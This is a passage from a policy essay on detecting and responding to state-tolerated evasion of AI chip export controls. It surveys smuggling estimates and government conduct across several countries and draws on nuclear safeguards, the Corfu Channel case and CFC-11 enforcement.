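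If the same government had agreed to enforce the controls, any failure to enforce them would be a breach, whatever the cause, and it would owe the other parties an explanation. It would have to pass a law and hire people, so having no power to open a crate would be a reasonable excuse in the first year but a poor one by the fifth. It would presumably also have to report the shipments it had licensed and stopped, and analysts could check those reports for one-sided errors. Most importantly, it would have a reason to hide a decision not to enforce, so obstruction would again be informative.

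### How many chips get through

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so estimates rest on reported deals and assumptions. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. They worked from public information and had to guess how much of the trade it missed.

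The other figures in the next table are in dollars. The last column converts them to numbers of chips at an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, which includes the chip's share of the server.

| Estimate | Method | Value | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, for 2024 | Public reports and assumptions | – | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times, for three months of 2025 | Sales contracts, company filings and interviews | at least $1 billion | 25,000 |
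| Super Micro indictment, for about three weeks of 2025 | Prosecutors' allegation | at least $510 million | 13,000 |
| Megaspeed's purchases over two years | Press reports | more than $4.8 billion | 120,000 |
| Megaspeed's alleged supply to Chinese firms | Press reports | more than $7.5 billion | 190,000 |

These rows overlap, so adding them up would count some chips twice. The Financial Times figure is a minimum, because it covers only deals that journalists could document. A year of trade at that pace would come to 100,000 chips, close to Grunewald and Fist's central estimate.

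Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from its data centres. The smaller of its two figures comes from Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), and the larger from Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026), which adds that the company denies wrongdoing. Neither figure measures smuggling. A Chinese firm can rent a chip in a Malaysian data centre and use it without moving it to China, and until November 2026 American rules were much less clear on such rentals than on shipments. If a quarter of the $4.8 billion worth of chips went on to China, that would be about 30,000 chips, and the rest may have stayed where Megaspeed said they were.

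### Singapore

In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies for suspected false declarations in connection with server purchases. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia and possibly beyond. That month prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation in a separate server case. In November 2026 they charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips each, those servers would contain about 7,300 chips.

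In these cases, Singapore is punishing people for lying to a supplier about who will use the servers, not for exporting them. A trader who sent the same servers to China without lying to anyone in Singapore might break no Singaporean law. The prosecutions are therefore good evidence that Singapore opposes fraud, but weaker evidence that it wants to keep chips out of China.

Singapore helped American investigators at a crucial point. The Department of Justice (2026) says that American export-control agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025 together with Singaporean law enforcement officials, and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. A government protecting the company would have been less likely to send its own officials. But Singapore insists that its investigations did not result from any foreign request, perhaps because it doesn't want to appear to enforce another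 country's law.

In February 2026, Singapore police concluded that there was not enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, so they issued a warning and barred her from returning. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore had asked for information about Super Micro in 2025 and received little help, and that the authorities cited the limited information when they explained the lack of evidence. This offers an explanation for the mild outcome other than official tolerance. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

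One-sided errors are hard to look for in Singapore's case, because it never committed to declaring its chips to anyone. Many companies receive their bills in Singapore and their goods elsewhere, which is why Singapore accounted for about 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year but received less than 2 percent of its shipments. This well-known gap can look like a one-sided error, but Nvidia published both numbers itself.

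Singapore's government says that it has no legal duty to enforce the controls, an argument that does not depend on its capacity to do so. It has not claimed that it lacks the capacity, and its general competence would count against such a claim. No published evidence shows that Singaporean officials helped to hide anything. American officials reportedly believe that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, which China calls a smear. Even if they are right, any skilled concealment at Megaspeed would be evidence about China's government, not Singapore's.

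The Singapore fraud prosecution and the Megaspeed inquiry may also be connected. ReporterWorld's *Nvidia chip network* (2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal has linked one of the people charged in Singapore to the Megaspeed network. If that is correct, an analyst who treats the two cases as independent signs of a leak, or of vigilance, is counting one network twice.

### Malaysia

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who exports American high-performance AI chips from the country, or moves them through it, to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead and obtain a permit. Unlike Singapore, Malaysia therefore has its own rule that a smuggler would break.

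Passing a law is weak evidence that a government intends to enforce it, because a government that wanted to placate Washington and let the trade continue might have done the same. The rule's first public test came sixteen months later, on 13 November 2026, when the trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again, and whether any such exports were lawful. The inquiry included the Megaspeed subsidiary's imports.

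The ministry can quickly look up the permits it has issued and still not know how many chips left without one, so not knowing that number does not show that the permit system failed. Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the month before the permit rule began. Chips that Megaspeed bought directly from Nvidia and exported immediately would not have needed such a permit, although false customs papers would still have been an offence.

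The dates of departure will therefore be more useful than the total. If most of the missing chips left before July 2025, they are weak evidence of how Malaysia enforces its rule. If they left afterwards and the ministry has no notice of them, the rule failed to catch them, and the investigator has to ask whether officials could have detected the shipments. Thousands of servers crossing one port under their own product codes would be hard to miss, but they would be easier to miss in boxes marked as computer parts.

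An analyst could use the trade-gap method from the study of Chinese tariff evasion to compare Singapore's recorded exports of servers to Malaysia with Malaysia's recorded imports, month by month, and see whether the gap changed when the permit rule began. The method would miss chips that entered Malaysia under a true description and left under a false one. A physical count is better for those, and Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips. Such an inventory would need to test whether the machines work, because the Super Micro case involved dummy servers.

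Malaysia has an obvious motive to tolerate chip leaks, because data centres have brought it a great deal of foreign investment. It also has a reason to enforce the controls, since that investment depends on American chips that Washington can cut off. Nothing published so far shows which motive has mattered more to its officials.

### Taiwan

Taiwan cannot easily treat the leak as a foreign matter, because it has export controls of its own. Taiwanese exporters need a permit to sell sensitive goods to buyers on its restricted list, which has included the Chinese technology company Huawei since June 2025. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung brought an indictment over 130 servers. If each server held eight chips, the total would be 1,040 chips, less than 1 percent of Grunewald and Fist's central estimate of the number smuggled in a year.

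An indictment lowers the odds that a government is tolerating the trade, but only modestly. If 60 percent of governments willing to enforce their controls would have brought at least one such case by now, and 30 percent of tolerant ones would have, an indictment halves the odds of tolerance. The share of credible leads that prosecutors pursued would be a better measure, but it is not public. A case over 130 servers also does not show whether customs officers caught a typical shipment or an unusually careless one.

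Taiwan's largest known leak came through chip manufacturing rather than server smuggling. In October 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after silicon it had made for Sophgo turned out to match a part inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, later cited government officials who believed that Huawei had obtained more than two million such pieces of silicon. That would be enough for about a million of Huawei's newer processors, which use two each. Each processor is weaker than an H100, but the leak could still exceed a year of server smuggling.

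A customs officer could not have caught the alleged deception, because the goods went to a named customer under a true description. The identity of the company behind the order was allegedly false. TSMC knew the design it was making and was better placed to ask whose it was. It also took the matter to the US Commerce Department, which is evidence against concealment by the company. Neither fact is strong evidence about the Taiwanese government.

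### China

American officials need the Chinese government's permission to visit a Chinese buyer, and under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges and accompanies the visits. The ministry allowed no visits for more than two years before the United States threatened to list unchecked firms. This was obstruction, but a government that regards the controls as illegitimate would refuse visits to honest firms too. The refusal therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for any one firm, meaning it is about as likely whether the firm is honest or not.

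The evidence about capacity is better. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that China had sent teams of customs officers to major ports to check semiconductor imports. Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips instead of the weaker chips Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The officers then extended their checks to smuggled advanced chips. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had told import agents that Nvidia's H200 could not enter the country.

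This comparison is unusually clean because the ports and the customs service stayed the same while the instruction from Beijing changed. China could evidently have done more to stop the chips before, so incapacity is a poor explanation for the earlier inflow. The comparison is limited, however, because the chips designed for China arrived openly, with correct papers. An officer who can turn away a declared shipment may still miss a server in a mislabeled crate.

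Chinese buyers sometimes made no effort to hide their purchases. In January 2024 Reuters reviewed public tender documents and found that dozens of military bodies, state institutes and universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips. Harbin Institute of Technology bought six A100s, the model before the H100, in May 2023, and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China bought one in December 2022. Both universities were already on an American blacklist.

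On the test of skilled hiding, the open tenders count against deliberate concealment, because an evader that knows it is breaking a promise does not advertise the breach. The universities probably bought openly because they thought they were doing nothing wrong, since Chinese law did not forbid the purchases. The suppliers had much more reason for secrecy, because American law could reach them.

The concentration test is less useful here. Reuters found buyers of strategic interest because it searched for military and state buyers, and most private companies do not publish tenders. Seven A100s are also far too few for a large training run. To find out whether China's government directs smuggled chips towards military uses, an analyst would need to know who received the tens of thousands of other chips.

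China's conduct fits the factual part of tolerated evasion because its authorities could probably have stopped much of the trade and chose not to. But they had no duty to enforce US controls, and they said so publicly.

### The United States

Because the United States wrote the controls, it cannot claim that it never agreed to enforce them, but it can claim that it lacks the capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025, less than two-fifths of the value of the servers that allegedly went from Super Micro's customer to China in about three weeks that spring. Grunewald and Fist noted that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The department's auditors described lost and unfinished end-use checks, which are what one would expect from an office with so little money and staff.

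But the American government decides how large the bureau is. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal 2026 and could have given it that amount sooner. A foreign analyst applying the selective-competence test would notice that the same government filmed a smuggler with a hair dryer but took months to discover that nobody had carried out 23 inspections. This is probably because prosecutors have a few large cases while the export office has thousands of small ones. American analysts should be ready to accept the same explanation from Malaysia.

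Some leaks look more like policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, and in January 2026 the bureau began to consider such sales case by case. It has since reportedly approved H200 sales to a firm whose office was vacant. The approval alone doesn't show whether an overworked licensing officer failed to check the address or knew that the White House wanted the sales to go through.

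The licensing file could help separate deliberate concealment from weak enforcement. If officers check the addresses of nearly all machine tool buyers but few H200 buyers, workload is a poor explanation, because busy officers should check buyers of the more dangerous goods first. A reviewer's written objection that a superior overruled would be even stronger evidence of concealment. If the bureau approves sales of other goods to empty offices about as often, the cause is probably carelessness.

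The Megaspeed investigation also leaves both explanations open. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times account. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel told the Commerce Department's agents by email that a senior official, Jeffrey Kessler, had given the company permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book, according to a Commerce official. Some officials thought the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

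According to the two departments' joint statement, Commerce opened the case in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed in June, after which the Justice Department took the lead. The statement does not mention the emails or the pause. The two accounts are compatible, since prosecutors often ask another agency to stand aside to avoid disturbing a criminal case.

Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the visit, as AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports. Eleven days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, to whom he is not related. An agency that can list a company within days of a scandal probably had enough staff to do it earlier. Commerce may have held back to protect the criminal investigation,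 or it may have received new evidence, but lack of capacity is the weakest explanation for the delay.

Singapore's complaint about Super Micro should be judged by the same tests as an American complaint about Singapore. If Singapore sent its request to American authorities, their limited help slowed an investigation into a leak that the United States wanted stopped. Grand-jury secrecy or a pending case would be an innocent explanation, but an American official who got so little help from a foreign government would probably have called it obstruction.

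The American government cites its own record of 17 people charged in six investigations and penalties eighteen times higher than under the previous administration. Like seizure counts, these figures do not by themselves show that enforcement has improved.

### Licences for five countries

The United States released an interim final rule on chip exports on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later and is open to public comment until January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

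The rule also covers rented computing power anywhere in the world. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, that many would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

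Because of this change, some computing that was arguably lawful in October will count as evasion in the spring. A rise in reported breaches at Malaysian data centres would reflect the new definition as well as anything Malaysia did. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so analysts should be cautious about counting those rentals as past breaches.

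The licence requirement does not depend on whether a government is incapable or acting in bad faith. The bureau justifies it by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five countries, which describes where chips go but not why. The risk could be high because officials are corrupt or few in number, or because the country has a large port and many data centres. In each case, the requirement works by moving the decision from the host government to Washington. The 60-day policy on end-use checks similarly penalises a firm without finding it at fault.

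The bureau says it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may penalise them with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. "Tolerate" implies that a government could act and chooses not to. The rule's summary does not say how the bureau would distinguish such a government from one that is unable to act, and it offers no training or money to a government that lacks inspectors. The rule also treats a country's failure to enforce American law as an offence, even if the country never agreed to enforce it.

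Grouping the five together hides large differences between them. Singapore has prosecuted people and taken part in a joint check. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found unused server racks without the chips. The empty racks suggest the chips were never in the building, which counts against the company. The raid counts slightly in Indonesia's favour because it was an act of cooperation.

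Thailand's vice minister for commerce said that the country did not want to be a transit hub and would "more closely scrutinize" companies, especially data centres. If Thailand can do this at short notice, it could presumably have done so sooner, although governments often promise more scrutiny than they can deliver. Singapore's ministries are seeking what they call trusted access for the country's companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Any government would say such things after losing easy access to chips, so the statements barely help distinguish concealment from weak enforcement.

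The rule will also add to the work of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which will have to judge licence applications for five more countries. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The bureau may have lacked the staff to draft it quickly, or the White House may have doubted that the bureau wanted to. Each application will include the buyer's name and a stated use, which investigators could later compare with what they find in the data halls. That would give the test for one-sided errors its first proper data.

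In the table, "unknown" means that there is no public evidence about the government's own conduct. Evidence against a company on its territory does not count.

| Government | Its own account | Obstruction | Errors in its favour | Skilled hiding | Concentration on valuable chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Punishes fraud, does not enforce foreign controls | No, joined the 2025 check | Unknown | None found | Unknown |
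| Malaysia | Requires permits, is checking for re-exports | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Taiwan | Enforces its own controls | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| China | Rejects the controls | Yes, for over two years | Unknown | No, some buyers published tenders | Unclear, searches favoured state buyers |
| United States | Cites prosecutions and penalties | Unclear, Singapore received little help | Unknown | None found | Partly, by open policy on H200s |
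| Indonesia | Is reviewing the new rule | No, raided an office for an FBI inquiry | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Thailand | Promises closer scrutiny | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Brazil | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

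## From a pattern to a formal finding and a response

Most entries in that table are "unknown", and a government that finds missing chips will rarely be able to wait until it knows more. Somebody has to decide whether a state broke the rules, whether it did so deliberately, and what to do about it. Nuclear experts disagree about whether a finding that a state broke the rules should depend on intent.

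### Whether intent should matter

James Acton, a physicist who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, argues in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* (2009) that the IAEA should not attach importance to a state's intentions, because its inspectors do not and cannot assess them. He says this leaves governments arguing about ambiguous activities with no way to settle the matter, and makes decisive action less likely.

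The idea of judging actions alone goes back to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. Under that plan, any country that mined uranium or built a reactor on its own would have been in breach, whatever its reasons, so inspectors would have had to prove only that the activity took place. *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (2009), a blog post by Acton on Arms Control Wonk, quotes the report's remark that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

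The nuclear treaty that states eventually adopted is harder to apply in this way because it lets them enrich uranium for peaceful purposes if they declare it. The worst offence, diverting material to weapons, is therefore defined partly by purpose. A compute agreement could avoid this difficulty. Scher and colleagues' draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP whatever the model is for, so inspectors would only have to establish the size of the run.

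Even Acton (2009) considers intent in the most serious cases. *Deterring Safeguards Violations* proposes that states assume the most serious deliberate breaches of the inspection rules also break the ban on making nuclear weapons. States would no longer have to prove that a government wanted a bomb, but they would still have to decide that its breach was deliberate.

In *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, proposes a fixed rule for the agency. Any special report on one state from the director general to the board would count as a report of noncompliance unless it explicitly states otherwise. At present, a lot depends on wording. The director general reported breaches of the "obligation to comply" by Iran and Libya, but failures to report by South Korea and Egypt. Goldschmidt thinks all four states were noncompliant, but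 the board made that finding only for Iran and Libya.

Goldschmidt's rule is less harsh than it sounds, because a finding need not lead to a penalty. In March 2004 the board found Libya noncompliant, reported it to the UN Security Council "for information purposes only", and commended it for correcting its violations. The United States lifted one set of sanctions the next month, and in 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council. Officials who know that a special report will count against a state may hide awkward cases in the annual summary instead. Goldschmidt considers this unlikely, since an agency that covered up a weapons programme would lose its credibility.

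Carlson calls Goldschmidt's approach rigid. The board has to report noncompliance to the Security Council, and he thinks a stream of minor cases would trivialise the term "noncompliance". He would let the board use its judgment. After a significant failure to declare, he would have the state show that its purpose was peaceful. He bases this shift in the burden of proof on the standard inspection agreement, which refers to diversion "for purposes unknown".

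Carlson added in 2022 that the board cannot conclude that a state diverted material merely because nobody knows what the material was for; the evidence has to make diversion more likely than not. The board can still act against a state for failing to offer reassurance. A state that refuses to cooperate at all is noncompliant for that reason alone, and the board need not decide what it was hiding.

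### South Korea in 2004

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at its atomic energy research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they produced only 200 milligrams, enriched to 10.2 percent on average and up to 77 percent. Scientists had also made about 154 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal in the 1980s and run a small plutonium separation experiment in 1982.

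South Korea's earlier conduct looked like concealment. It did not acknowledge the plutonium work when inspectors raised it in 1999, and it had described the irradiated fuel as unirradiated in a 1983 report. It refused two requests to visit its laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but would not let them take samples, and it still maintained that the laser research involved no nuclear material. Carlson's table nevertheless has "no" under obstruction, perhaps because South Korea cooperated once it had admitted the experiments. Changing that one entry would cut the likelihood ratio for obstruction from 2.3 to about 1.1.

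The refusals are partly excusable, because the agency had asked for the two visits as a voluntary gesture and the agreement that widened its rights of access took effect only in February 2004. The false statements are harder to excuse, but it is unclear who knew they were false. The government said only the institute's president had authorised the laser experiments. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* suggests that the institute thought it could hide the experiments because they involved so little material, and that the science ministry failed to report them out of ignorance. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA*, a news report on the case, cites a diplomatic source who thought more senior officials had probably known. The source pointed to the 14 government scientists involved, the expensive equipment and the past attempts to deceive inspectors.

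In November 2004 the board expressed "serious concern", welcomed South Korea's cooperation and made no finding of noncompliance.

Acton's approach would have produced a quick finding, because undeclared enrichment broke the agreement regardless of who had approved it. It might also have been fairer. At an event described by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2009), Acton noted that the United States had raised few public concerns about South Korea, its ally, while drawing attention to violations by Iran and North Korea.

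Goldschmidt's rule would also have led to a finding of noncompliance, since the director general had sent the board a special report on South Korea. He wanted the board to correct its decision by declaring South Korea noncompliant, commending its cooperation and informing the Security Council without seeking a penalty. He thinks politics partly explains the original outcome. South Korea was taking part in talks about North Korea's nuclear programme, and the board had not yet made a finding against Iran.

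Carlson's approach can justify what the board did. Undeclared enrichment was significant and its purpose was unclear, so South Korea had to provide reassurance. It then opened its sites and let inspectors take samples and interview scientists. The IAEA later concluded that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The same approach would have been much harder on South Korea in March 2004, when it was still denying the experiments.

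Goldschmidt's solution seems the best of the three for this case because it would have recorded a clear breach without accusing South Korea of wanting a bomb. Its main drawback is that it might discourage confessions. South Korea disclosed the laser experiments itself, although inspectors had been asking about the laser centre for almost two years. A state that expects to be reported to the Security Council may prefer to say nothing.

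Much of the dispute is about what follows from a finding. If a finding of noncompliance is likely to bring penalties, governments will argue about intent before making one. A compute agreement could reduce this problem by recording breaches whether or not they were deliberate, and considering intent only when choosing a response. It would need to set a minimum size for recorded breaches, or a laboratory that forgot to register ten H200s would get the same treatment as a building with 20,000 unregistered chips.

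### Evidence that only the accused state holds

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain claimed that Albania had laid the mines, had connived with Yugoslavia to lay them, or at least had known about them. The International Court of Justice (1949) treated these as separate claims needing separate proof.

Britain offered no evidence that Albania had laid the mines. To show that Albania had connived with Yugoslavia in laying them, it produced a witness who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships, and it pointed to the alliance between Albania and Yugoslavia. The court wanted more certainty for such a grave charge, and it never established who had laid the mines.

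On the third claim, the court held that Albania's control of its own waters neither proved that it knew about the mines nor shifted the burden of proof. But a state with exclusive control of a territory also controls most of the evidence there. The court therefore allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

Some of that evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. It had watched the channel closely, fired towards British cruisers in May 1946 and demanded that foreign ships ask permission to pass. After British minesweepers found the minefield, Albania complained about the minesweepers but not the mines, and opened no inquiry.

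The court's experts also calculated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours and that the minelayers would have passed about 500 metres from the shore. On a moonless night, they sent a small blacked-out ship past an Albanian lookout post, and observers there clearly saw and heard it. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn the destroyers, which Albanian lookouts had reported almost two hours before the first explosion.

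The court's reasoning resembles the test of selective competence, because Albania's vigilance made its claim of ignorance hard to believe. It also suggests how to deal with tolerated evasion, since the court held Albania liable for failing to act on what it knew, without proof that it had ordered anything. *Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment on the judgment, argues that the court's approach to evidence had "the practical effect of shifting the burden of proof". Even so, Britain had to exclude reasonable doubt, a much stricter standard than Carlson's balance of probabilities.

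For the unregistered cluster, an investigator would need an equivalent of the lookout post. At one kilowatt per chip, 20,000 H100s draw about 20 megawatts. If a government office has to approve every electricity connection of that size, somebody there knew about the building, but may have thought it was a factory. An application that described the building as an AI data centre would be much stronger evidence that the government knew what it was. If asked about the cluster, the state would also have to say what it had done to find out, because the court held that a government cannot answer such a request just by saying it did not know.

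### How sure a government needs to be

Reasonable doubt and the balance of probabilities are different answers to the question of how much certainty is enough. Decision theory derives the answer from the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a breach is deliberate, C1 the cost of a false accusation, and C2 the cost of missing real evasion. Treating the breach as deliberate has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and treating it as innocent has an expected cost of p × C2. The first is smaller when:

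p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If missing an evasion would do nine times as much harm as a false accusation, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Nine in ten of the states a government treated as evaders at exactly that threshold would be innocent. That threshold is reasonable for an inspection, which an innocent state can accept with little harm, but reckless for a public accusation, because the government would be asserting something it believed was probably false.

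C1 and C2 therefore have to be worked out separately for each response. C1 becomes the harm the response would do if the state were innocent, and C2 the harm it would prevent if the state were evading. The values of C1 and C2 in this table are invented.

| Response | C1 | C2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent inspection | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Formal finding of deliberate evasion | 10 | 10 | 50% |
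| Sanctions | 60 | 20 | 75% |

For the computing centre with nine missing days of logs, the probability that there was a hidden run and the government took part in it was 16 percent. That is enough for an inspection but not for a finding or sanctions. If the ministry had withheld the electricity readings, the probability would have been 40 percent, which would still justify only an inspection.

Analysts who disagree about the starting probability of deliberate concealment may still agree on what to do first. With obstruction and skilled hiding counted once, the four signatures at the unregistered cluster raised the probability from 5 to 46 percent for one analyst and from 25 to 84 percent for another. Both would inspect the cluster, but only the second would support sanctions.

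The formula is easy to abuse because nobody can measure the costs. A government that fears a catastrophe from a secret training run can set C2 so high that the slightest suspicion justifies almost any response. It should then count catastrophic outcomes in C1 too, since sanctions or an attack on an innocent nuclear power could lead to one. A formal finding of deliberate evasion is a statement about what happened, so it should require a probability above 50 percent regardless of C1 and C2.

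The formula also leaves out the value of learning more. An inspection can raise or lower p before a government takes a step it can't easily undo.

### Notice, help and a deadline

A state's reaction to being told about a breach can also be evidence. Foreign governments tell the state what they have found, offer help, set a deadline for fixing the breach, and watch what happens. After that, the state can't claim that it didn't know, and it will find it harder to claim that it lacked the means to fix the breach.

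Suppose that 80 percent of incapable states would fix the problem by the deadline if they had help, compared with 40 percent of evading states. A breach that continues past the deadline then has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3, which triples the odds of evasion. A breach that stops has a ratio of 40/80, or 0.5, which halves them. Stopping is fairly weak evidence of innocence because evaders may also stop once they are caught.

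The deadline has to suit the task. Goldschmidt thought that the IAEA's board should have given Syria 30 days in 2008 to open the sites and records it was withholding, with a special inspection to follow if it refused. Thirty days is ample for opening sites and records, which mainly takes permission. The nine officials in the telecommunications ministry might need much longer to build a reliable register, and the 20,000 chips could be used for several large training runs in the meantime. Foreign governments could therefore ask for electricity meters on the building, or a halt to large jobs there, while the officials work. An honest state would lose little by agreeing to the meters, so a refusal would be some evidence of concealment.

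### CFC-11 in eastern China

Something close to this procedure followed the discovery that factories were again using CFC-11, a refrigerant and foam-making chemical that destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol had ended its reported production worldwide by 2010, but in 2018 scientists announced that emissions had risen unexpectedly. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China* that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using the chemical to make insulating foam. Scientists later traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* from NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere.

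China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, as HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports. China said in a 2019 submission published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) that 370 local enforcement officers had attended training on inspections and portable testing equipment. Ten chemical producers had also set up a hotline and a reward fund for whistle-blowers.

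The next table gives emissions in thousands of tonnes a year, from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature’s 18 February 2021* (2021).

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the rise | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017, during it (world figure may include 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019, after notice | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Emissions from eastern China fell by about two-thirds. This is good evidence that by 2019 the Chinese authorities could stop most of the illegal production, so incapacity would be a poor excuse if the production started again. It is weaker evidence about what they could have done in 2013, before they had trained those officers. The Environmental Investigation Agency's work suggested that inspectors had rarely visited foam factories, according to Solar Daily.

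The timing is also less clear than the table suggests. Measurements of two related chemicals, one used to make CFC-11 and one usually produced alongside it, imply that production in eastern China declined during 2017 and 2018. Some of the decline may therefore have come before the public announcement and had other causes.

The intent behind the earlier production remains uncertain. In August 2018 Chinese inspectors seized 30 tonnes of CFC-11 in two raids, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*. Eastern China had been emitting roughly 7,000 tonnes a year more than before the rise. The seizures may have been small because the inspectors missed most of the producers, because the producers shut down when they heard the news, or because local officials preferred not to find them. None of this evidence shows that the government in Beijing ordered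 the production, and companies can break such a ban for profit without help from officials.

Emissions fell even though nobody had settled the question of intent, which supports Acton's view that enforcement need not wait for an answer. But China may have given up little of strategic value by closing some chemical plants. A government would presumably be much less willing to stop a training run that it thought would give it a military advantage.

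Foreign scientists could also check the result without China's permission, because the wind carried the gas to stations elsewhere in eastern Asia. But gaps in the global monitoring network kept them from locating the rest of the emissions. A training run releases nothing comparable into the air, so outsiders would depend much more on meters and visits that the state has to allow.

Stopping a breach does not undo it. NOAA estimates that products in eastern China held about 75,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013, and this will leak out slowly. Similarly, a state that registers its hidden cluster on the day of the deadline may keep a model it has already trained.

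### Once violators know the tests

A body that makes formal findings has to give reasons, so states will learn which patterns it treats as signs of concealment. A careful violator can then avoid them. It can admit inspectors to most buildings, add a few errors that count against it, and leave some unimportant clusters unregistered along with the important one. It can also lease the hall that holds the important cluster to a tenant, leave the cluster undisguised, and let the missing registration form look like an oversight.

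Honest states will change their behaviour as well. In the earlier example, 60 percent of evading states and 15 percent of incapable ones refused a visit. If publishing the tests cut those figures to 20 and 5 percent, a refusal would still have a likelihood ratio of 4, but allowing a visit would have a ratio of 80/95, or 0.84, instead of 0.47. Allowing a visit would then lower the odds of evasion by only about a sixth, instead of roughly halving them.

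Excuses that an agency is known to accept have a similar effect. Some of Egypt's undeclared nuclear experiments had appeared in scientific publications, and Goldschmidt warned against accepting this as a defence. A state with a secret programme could mention its experiments in a publication and later call its failure to declare them an oversight. Similarly, if a compute agency regularly forgave missing entries for leased halls, evaders would have a good reason to use leased halls.

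Avoiding the signatures is still risky for a violator. If it admits inspectors, they may find what it is hiding, and each error it deliberately makes against its own interest may bring more inspectors. An agency can increase that risk by publishing its tests but choosing sites at random and keeping the list secret. The violator would then have to make every hall safe to inspect, including the one with the training run.
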